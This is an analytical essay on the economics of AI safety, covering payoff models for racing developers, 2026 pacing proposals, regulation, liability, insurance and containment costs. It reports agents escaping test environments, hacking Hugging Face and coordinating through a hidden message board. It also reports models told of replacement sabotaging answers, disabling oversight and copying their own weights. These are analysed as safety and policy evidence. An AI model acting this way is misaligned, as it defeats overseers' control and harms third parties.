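- Shared downside: all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. It should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cheats alone and d if both cheat. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma these were 80, 35, 115 and 70, in millions of dollars. Cheating pays 35 more whatever p is, so trust alone achieves nothing, and only a penalty above $35 million would make the developer cooperate. In the stag hunt they were 80, −10, 70 and 30, and the developer cooperates if it is more than 80% sure of its rival. A $20 million penalty lowers that threshold to 40%. A modest penalty can therefore work well in a stag hunt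 and fail completely in a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies can improve some of these conditions without a law. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, going first is less of a disadvantage, because the company gains staff. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite the practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters.

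Industries have also tried to police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor its programme and impose real sanctions. Askell and colleagues also concede that arriving first may matter less in AI than they assume, since later companies can copy the leader's research. If so, developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

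### The proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development, or control how soon more capable systems arrive. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

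His November essay outlined a federal law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to build better AI.
- Government would control the pace of development more generally. Amodei favours holding back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

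The speed limit is the most specific of these. It would bar a developer from using a significantly more capable model to make later ones more capable for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without any human understanding how. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that only a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited its Gemini model's progress to self-improvement. Anthropic is therefore restricting a method that a rival is already using, and a rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

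The AI Futures Project wants a much greater slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for US law. The law could require developers to temporarily stop improving their models. It could require them to devote at least 70% of their computing to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It could restrict the models they use for AI research to those that finished training about nine months earlier. Or it could have outside assessors enforce a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Even under that ceiling, a developer that stayed at the limit for a year would run an 11% risk of catastrophe.

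In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which companies publish audited accounts of their computing and cap the share they use for capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%.

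Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use that time to negotiate something more durable. Lifland explains that the group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

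### What the Accord and the Paris Call require

Two agreements already exist, and neither limits speed. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
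- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to review what the auditors find

The signers also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

In Gan's model, safety measures lose some of their effect without a speed limit because developers respond by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at full speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But competing developers would raise the share of their computing used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. This result depends on developers estimating the danger correctly and responding to small changes in it, which real companies may not do.

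The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, has broader membership but weaker terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promise outside testing in suitable cases and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

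Both agreements may increase trust, and shared alerts are useful in themselves. But neither agreement does much to change the $30 million in the payoff table, because a company that skips an expensive precaution can still win customers from one that takes it.

### Who pays for a shared delay

If all developers stop for the same length of time, the leader keeps its lead, but it still has the most idle chips to pay for and probably the most profit to postpone. A badly drafted rule could also shrink that lead. If a waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, the leader has to wait after each new model, while a follower whose models only match existing ones does not. The leader then has a reason to train models that fall just short of the threshold. The leader also bears the slowdown in one outcome that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, in which the follower always races and the leader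 pauses until either safety or the follower catches up.

A follower bound by the same pause does not narrow the gap through its own research, though it can study what the leader has already released. It also has less revenue to pay for evaluators and secure facilities. If these cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), they take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion and 10% if it earns $500 million.

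The effect on a small entrant depends mostly on whether the rule applies to it. An exempt entrant can improve while the frontier does not advance. One that is covered may find a percentage limit much harder to meet than a large company would, because a start-up with few customers can't use 70% of its computing to serve them. Exempting companies below some level of capability would solve this, but an entrant would face the full burden of the rule as soon as it became a serious competitor.

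Customers wait longer for better models and cannot avoid the wait by switching suppliers, but they may get more use of the existing ones. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the computing that serves customers grows 2.7 times, which could mean lower prices or higher usage limits. That would help customers a good deal while developers are short of computing, as OpenAI was in September, but it would do little for those whose task no current model can do.

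### Countries that do not join

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China. Amodei had argued similarly in an earlier essay that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic ones slowed down. He now thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as chip export controls. Lifland and colleagues add that a US slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

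*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this effect into a model. In the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because the follower loses a source of ideas as the gap closes. Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement and uses it as an input, so the model doesn't independently confirm it.

In the model, if the follower keeps racing, a waiting period that restricts AI research to older models lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall risk. Most of the delay comes late, when AI models are already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Minimum computing shares spread the delay more evenly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a colleague (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) also slightly prefer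 caps on research computing to waiting periods, although they would ideally have both.

An agreement with China would remove the problem for as long as it lasted. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the two Cold War superpowers, which opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors in 1987. A pause in AI would be harder to maintain because computing keeps growing during it, so the later a country cheated, the faster it would catch up. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. The other side then has less time to respond, and deterring cheating requires more monitoring. In this example, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

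The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's illustrative figures suggest that a pause this long would need joint safety research, limits on new chips or much cheaper monitoring.

### Protecting incumbents

Some critics suspect that developers want a slowdown for commercial reasons. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), argues that a pause could delay stricter laws, give overstretched companies time to recover their spending, and block smaller and Chinese competitors through expensive standards and chip controls. It adds that a pause could also provide a convenient excuse for a plateau in performance. That last point now looks weak, because progress in the autumn of 2026 was much faster than before.

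The charge about smaller competitors is more serious, because fixed costs do favour large companies. It applies more to a long list of required audits, which mostly adds fixed costs, than to a cap on research computing, which would restrict the leading companies' main source of advantage. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law, and would let states set stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either.

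A bill's content is better evidence of whom it protects than its sponsor's motives are. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, safety advocates objected that a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it. This is a good reason not to let developers write the rules alone. They may also lack the influence to do so, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's latest proposals outside Anthropic.

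Competition law is also an obstacle. An agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like an agreement to restrict output, which normally harms customers. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US law is more lenient towards groups that develop technical standards, and courts weigh the benefits of qualifying agreements against the harm to competition. Agreements on testing and security are therefore easier to defend than agreements on release dates. A law requiring a delay would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

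### Checking compliance

A developer that secretly breaks a common rule gains a head start on rivals that obey it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule, including a waiting period, depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Otherwise a company could obey the rule on the chips that inspectors see and break it on the rest.

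Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capability research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. Classification is the hardest step, because a safety experiment can also improve capability. The plan counts any work that improves capability as capability research, which is cautious but could discourage useful safety work.

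In the plan's longer online version, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If research speed rises with the square root of computing, as Gan assumes, the company would progress about 18% faster. That would be a useful advantage, but probably not enough to make the rule pointless.

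Auditors also need to be independent. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the framework includes a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### How much safety a delay buys

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the waiting period because the wait recurs with each new model. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

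Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Gan's assumptions about safety research let us compare these views. The table starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe and assumes that, during the delay, safety research continues at its normal pace and nothing goes wrong.

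| Extra time for safety research | Probability of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% |
| 5 months | 59% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 16% |
| 5 years | 1% |

Both could be right on these figures. A year or two reduces the risk a great deal, but still leaves a level that few people would accept from any other technology. The waiting period alone achieves much less. However, Gan's assumptions rest on the AI Futures Project's own judgements, so the table can't settle who is right. Safety research may also stall without stronger models to study, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

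The two sides also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would hold back models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, which avoids delaying models that are demonstrably safe. Lifland wants the government to have the power to hold models back, but doubts that anyone can yet measure risk well enough to avoid contested decisions. For now, he prefers caps on computing, which are cruder, but an auditor can check compliance without determining how dangerous a model is.

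Others oppose a halt because of what the world would lose. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and resume later from a worse position. He is more open to pacing but complains that nobody has settled what it means. Delay also postpones benefits, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so a slowdown that delays it by one year means 10 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay still saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of them, the reduction has to exceed 1.25 points. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny could reasonably reject the delay on these grounds. For anyone who puts the risk at 10%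 or more, the better argument against a slowdown is that it might not reduce the risk at all, because countries outside the agreement would keep going or developers would waste the time.

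## The argument that safety is a condition for deployment

A developer may have a reason to pay for safety regardless of what its rivals do or agree to. It can earn money from a model only where customers trust it and governments allow it, so it may earn less from a very capable model that few people can use than from a slightly weaker one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the general point in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption".

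In its simplest form, the argument is

revenue = value of the model's capability × share of uses open to it

The share has to be weighted by value, since losing a bank as a user matters more than losing a hobbyist. Safety work may slightly lower the value of the capability, but it raises the share.

Suppose a model would earn 100 if everyone who could benefit from it used it. Without safety work, the developer can reach only 60% of that market and earns 60. Safety work costs 10 and lowers the model's potential earnings to 95, but lets the developer reach 90% of the market. The developer then earns 95 × 90% − 10 = 75.5, which is 15.5 more than without the safety work.

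Write V₀ and u₀ for the value and the share without safety work, V₁ and u₁ for the same quantities with it, and c for its cost. Safety work pays when

V₁u₁ − c > V₀u₀

With these figures, the result reverses if safety work opens less than about 74% of the market or costs more than 25.5, if the model's potential value falls below about 78, or if more than 75.5% of the market was already open. The share already open varies a great deal between products, as two more invented cases illustrate.

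| Product | Open without safety work | Open with it | Earnings without | Earnings with, after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 90% | 60 | 75.5 |
| Entertainment chatbot | 85% | 92% | 85 | 77.4 |
| Agent for banks | 30% | 80% | 30 | 66 |

The argument also justifies only as much safety as buyers and governments demand. If the first 5 units of safety spending open 88% of the market and the next 5 open another two percentage points, which bring in only 1.9 units, a developer interested in profit would stop after the first 5.

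### Why customers pay for safer models

A model's mistakes often hurt the business that uses it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses an industry in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A chatbot reduces an agency's costs, but its mistakes can damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines.

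The developer first decides how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of data it collects. Each firm then bargains with the developer over a fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive accidents are, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. If b is 8 and β is 1, doubling N from 4 to 8 cuts the accident cost from 2 to 1. A firm with no help from the developer adds data until

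N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A is how much the firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls by one. With β at 1, firms buy twice as much safety data if accidents become four times as expensive.

In Tsoy's main analysis the developer is never liable for accidents, but it still has a reason to prevent them. A safer model is worth more to the firms, and bargaining gives the developer some, but not all, of the extra value. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the developer $30 million and be worth $10 million to each of five agencies in separate markets. The agencies would gain $50 million in total, but if bargaining gives the developer half, it receives $25 million and will not make the improvement. The agencies may make up some of the shortfall in safety with their own data, at greater expense.

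Competition raises the agencies' own spending on safety. Each agency counts the bookings that a safer chatbot wins from its rivals as a gain, although moving bookings between agencies doesn't increase the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that, when β is 1, five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) each aim for a level of safety about 53% higher than the level that would maximise their combined profit.

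Adding competitors does not always make products safer. With the same inputs, each of five firms aims for about 17% less safety than each of two would, because it sells less and has less profit to protect. The developer's incentive differs because it can charge more firms for the same improvement.

Tsoy's result is about competition between firms that buy AI, so it doesn't contradict the models in which competing developers cut corners on safety. The main analysis has only one developer, leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful. The paper explains well why a travel agency would pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice, but it can't show how large the effect is in real markets.

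Sales figures offer some support, though other causes are hard to rule out. On February 28, 2026, a day after Anthropic's dispute with the US government over limits on military use, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US rankings, overtaking ChatGPT. A news report reposted by Lightsource attributes some of this to the dispute, which it says helped the brand with consumers. But publicity alone can make people download an app, and a free download brings in little money. The same report lists Claude Code, a programming tool, among the company's fastest-growing products, but businesses probably bought it mainly because it was good at programming.

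Consumers have often accepted products with known faults. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, even though the systems were unreliable at some simple tasks. Most of the market for everyday consumer use was evidently already open to them, as it was to DALL·E 2's less restricted rivals. Developers could test the argument better with records of lost sales to businesses, which would show how often buyers turned down a model over safety and how often over price, quality or too many refusals.

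### Laws and orders that can close a market

A government can keep a product off the market even if customers want it. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

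Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU (an invented share), losing access to that market would cost it almost $14 billion in revenue a year. The power to restrict access is therefore the stronger incentive, provided developers think the Commission would use it.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. It is unclear whether the Act covers this kind of testing, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption applies. If they are right, the Act gives developers much less reason to contain the models they are still testing than to make the models they sell safe.

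On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Brings Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department then lifted the restrictions, and the models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

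A rough calculation suggests how much 19 days without a model can cost. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.7 billion, judging by its third-quarter revenue and growth rate, or roughly $2.4 billion every 19 days. If a fifth of that depended on the two models, and half of the affected customers switched to older versions of Claude, the company lost about $240 million. Both shares are guesses, and the loss would be larger if some customers left for good.

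More safety work might not have avoided the order. A June executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's article argues that the result is nevertheless a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. A developer that can't see the standard has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but it can't work out how much safety spending will keep its model on sale.

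State laws have clearer requirements and weaker penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that these developers must also publish frameworks, but must report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

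Compliance with these laws is probably cheap for the largest companies, although good estimates are scarce. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance combined. Even $300 million would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and much of it would pay for research that no state law requires. The laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do, so a company with fairly weak protections could comply as long as it described them accurately.

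Some developers also set their own safety conditions for release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that follows such a rule cannot sell the model without the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety conditions. But companies write these rules and can relax them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

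### Lawsuits and insurance

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a ruling against OpenAI would make weak containment a legal risk even before a developer sells anything. That would considerably strengthen the financial case for sandboxes and monitors.

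Liability encourages care only if careful companies can expect to lose less than careless ones. A suit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed four days earlier would not distinguish between the two. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies, and cites warnings of danger from the companies' leaders. If anything, citing those warnings discourages executives from speaking openly about risk.

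Character.AI, which offers AI companions, shows how badly a company can do after its product harms people. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation, subject to court approval.

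The lawsuits may not have been the only cause, since the company also faced much larger competitors. But the sale suggests part of the user base had become a liability. The company said in its December announcement that the service would keep running, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not pass to the buyer.

Liability also deters less when a company is "judgment-proof", the legal term for being too poor to pay the damages it owes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. Halving that risk saves society an expected $5 billion a year, but saves the company only $500 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The company would therefore reject a precaution that cost $1 billion a year, even though the expected benefit to society would be five times that amount.

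Insurance could correct some of this. Insurers of boilers, buildings and cars make cover conditional on inspections and standards, and charge riskier customers more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their monitoring and pricing more than make up for this. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks they could for frontier AI, but only with government help. Trout proposes requiring a few large developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that they own jointly.

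That cover is largely missing now. Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and AI Frontiers gives two reasons why nobody can properly insure extreme harm from AI. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for such a new technology, and the losses from a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital. Anthropic gave investors much the same warning about insurers' capacity.

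The article proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high yearly payment from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. A developer with a better safety record would pay less.

The proposal assumes that the fund would lose an average of 2% of its money a year, and that investors would demand four to six times that on top, because the risk is so hard to judge. The developer would then pay

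2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the fund each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

This seems too small to change a developer's behaviour much. If better safety halved the expected loss, a developer paying $10 million would save about $5 million a year, which is little compared with its existing safety budget. The fund would also cover only a tiny part of a trillion-dollar disaster. AI Frontiers describes these figures as a starting point and expects the market to grow to $3 billion to $5 billion, which would strengthen the incentive. Investors would still need a credible safety rating for each developer, and the outside audits in the voluntary White House Accord could supply some of the information for those ratings.

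### What an incident costs the developer

The Hugging Face break-in provides one of the few figures for losses that better safety might have prevented. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services that the company has not named. Experts estimate that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of computing to investigate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

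That alone would not justify an expensive precaution. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a similar incident from 50% to 10%. If each incident costs $15 million, the measure saves an expected $6 million a year. It pays for itself only if an incident costs more than $125 million.

The break-in may well have cost OpenAI that much, including legal bills, staff time and the pause in training. But the total should not include the whole cost of the company's new safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that these were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks would have required stronger security anyway.

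Cheap precautions are much easier to justify. The agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. At the time, the company was closely monitoring only its highest-risk work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was a basic part of monitoring them. An automated search of those logs costing $1 million a year would pay for itself, even at the lowest estimate of the investigation's cost, if it reduced the chance of an incident by more than 25 percentage points.

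OpenAI bears the victims' losses only if it compensates them or a court makes it pay. Its customers don't seem to have punished it much either. Two months after the break-in, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI was short of computing power. A very capable model can evidently sell well soon after a serious, widely reported safety failure. Sales might have been higher without the incident, but OpenAI could hardly have served many more customers that month.

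### When safety limits lose customers

Safety measures can also rule out some uses of a model, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department used two laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

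Anthropic first played down the effect on its business. In March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. But defence contractors were already dropping Claude, according to the report on Lightsource, and Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

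Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. She held that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), and she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

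On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the August ruling has lifted the broadest restrictions, but Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work.

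The appeals court's majority treated Anthropic's limits as a possible source of failure. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic also cites reliability in defending one of the limits, arguing that AI is not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. Customers may want a reliable model and still disagree with its developer about whether a restriction makes it more or less reliable.

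The estimate of billions of dollars in lost business comes from Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time and so had a reason to emphasise the damage. Anthropic could afford the loss in any case. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion to nearly $20 billion in the weeks around the start of the dispute, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might not have survived.

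The dispute could still put off other customers. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that buyers might demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a similar warning about the government's attitude to the company. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026), the prospectus also warned that the company's safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A government that can keep unsafe models off the market can also use that power against a company whose safety policies it dislikes.

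Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept all its monitoring, security and reliability training, so it lost the business because it refused particular uses, not because of its safety work in general.

### Protection that buyers cannot see

Customers can judge some kinds of safety. They notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a model leaks private data, and they can switch to a competitor. Trout concludes that insurers have much less to add for accidents that harm a product's own users, and for small risks in general, because market forces already reinforce liability. Market forces are much weaker for a catastrophe that mostly harms other people, such as an engineered pandemic, because few customers can tell whether a developer's protection against one works and most of the victims would never have bought the product.

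Even a well-informed customer would pay very little for such protection. Suppose a developer could cut the yearly risk of a fatal catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. For a customer who values avoiding their own death at $10 million, that is worth $50,000 a year. But if the customer accounts for a millionth of the developer's sales, and choosing a safer supplier reduces the risk in proportion, the choice is worth only five cents a year. The customer's protection depends almost entirely on which supplier other customers choose.

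Some measures protect against both kinds of harm. A bank has good reason to pay for a monitor that stops agents from exceeding their authority, and the same monitor might catch a model attempting something far worse. Better protection of a model's weights against theft is harder to sell. When Anthropic postponed a training run to improve its weight security, customers waited longer for the next model and got nothing they could use in return. Research on how to control models that don't exist yet is hard to sell for the same reason.

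Governments can make this kind of protection a condition of sale. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, and a moderate standard for the developer's model can raise the industry's profit. But a very strict standard can lead firms to stop using the model or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers ordinary accidents and assumes perfect enforcement. Enforcement would be much harder for catastrophes that have never happened, because inspectors would have no record of them to check.

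Suppose that, in the opening example, protection against catastrophes costs the developer another 10 and attracts no customers. Its earnings would fall from 75.5 to 65.5, which is still more than the 60 it would earn with no safety work. But it would earn the most by paying only for the safety that customers can see. If governments allowed only models with both kinds of safety onto the market, the developer would have to choose between earning 65.5 and earning nothing.

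## Whether cooperating with AI systems is cheaper than containing them

A law requiring every developer to pay for containment doesn't make monitors and sandboxes cheaper. Some writers think developers could avoid much of the expense by giving AI systems a reason to behave well. They argue that a system with its own aims will hide them from a developer who would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. The developer then adds monitors to find those aims, the system gets better at hiding them, and costs rise. They think a system that earns money and owns property needs less monitoring because it has something to lose by misbehaving.

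### Whether control provokes concealment

Lopez calls this cycle the "control paradox", and there is some evidence that it can start. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, and copied what they believed were their own weights to other servers.

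These tests suggest that a threat of replacement can provoke concealment, but the argument about cost depends on how much. Suppose each dollar of control provokes concealment that takes another k dollars to counter, which provokes more concealment, and so on. An initial $10 million then grows to

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10/(1 − k)

million dollars. If k is 0.2, the total is $12.5 million. If k is 0.9, it is $100 million, and if k is 1 or more, it never stops growing. The paradox therefore makes containment unaffordable only if k is close to 1 or above it.

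No one seems to have measured k, and it probably differs a lot between methods. OpenAI's researchers warned that training a model on how its written reasoning looks could make that reasoning less honest, which would be a clear case of a control method training a model to conceal things. A model has much less opportunity to learn concealment from a monitor whose findings are never used in training.

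### AI systems that pay their own way

Lopez proposes giving some AI systems a legal status called Digital Entity. To qualify, a system would have to pass a months-long behavioural assessment of whether it consistently tries to stay in existence, understands contracts and property, and keeps promises even when it would gain from breaking them. It would then have to buy liability insurance before starting work. It would own itself, choose its clients, keep its earnings, pay taxes and hosting bills, and use its own assets to cover any damage it caused.

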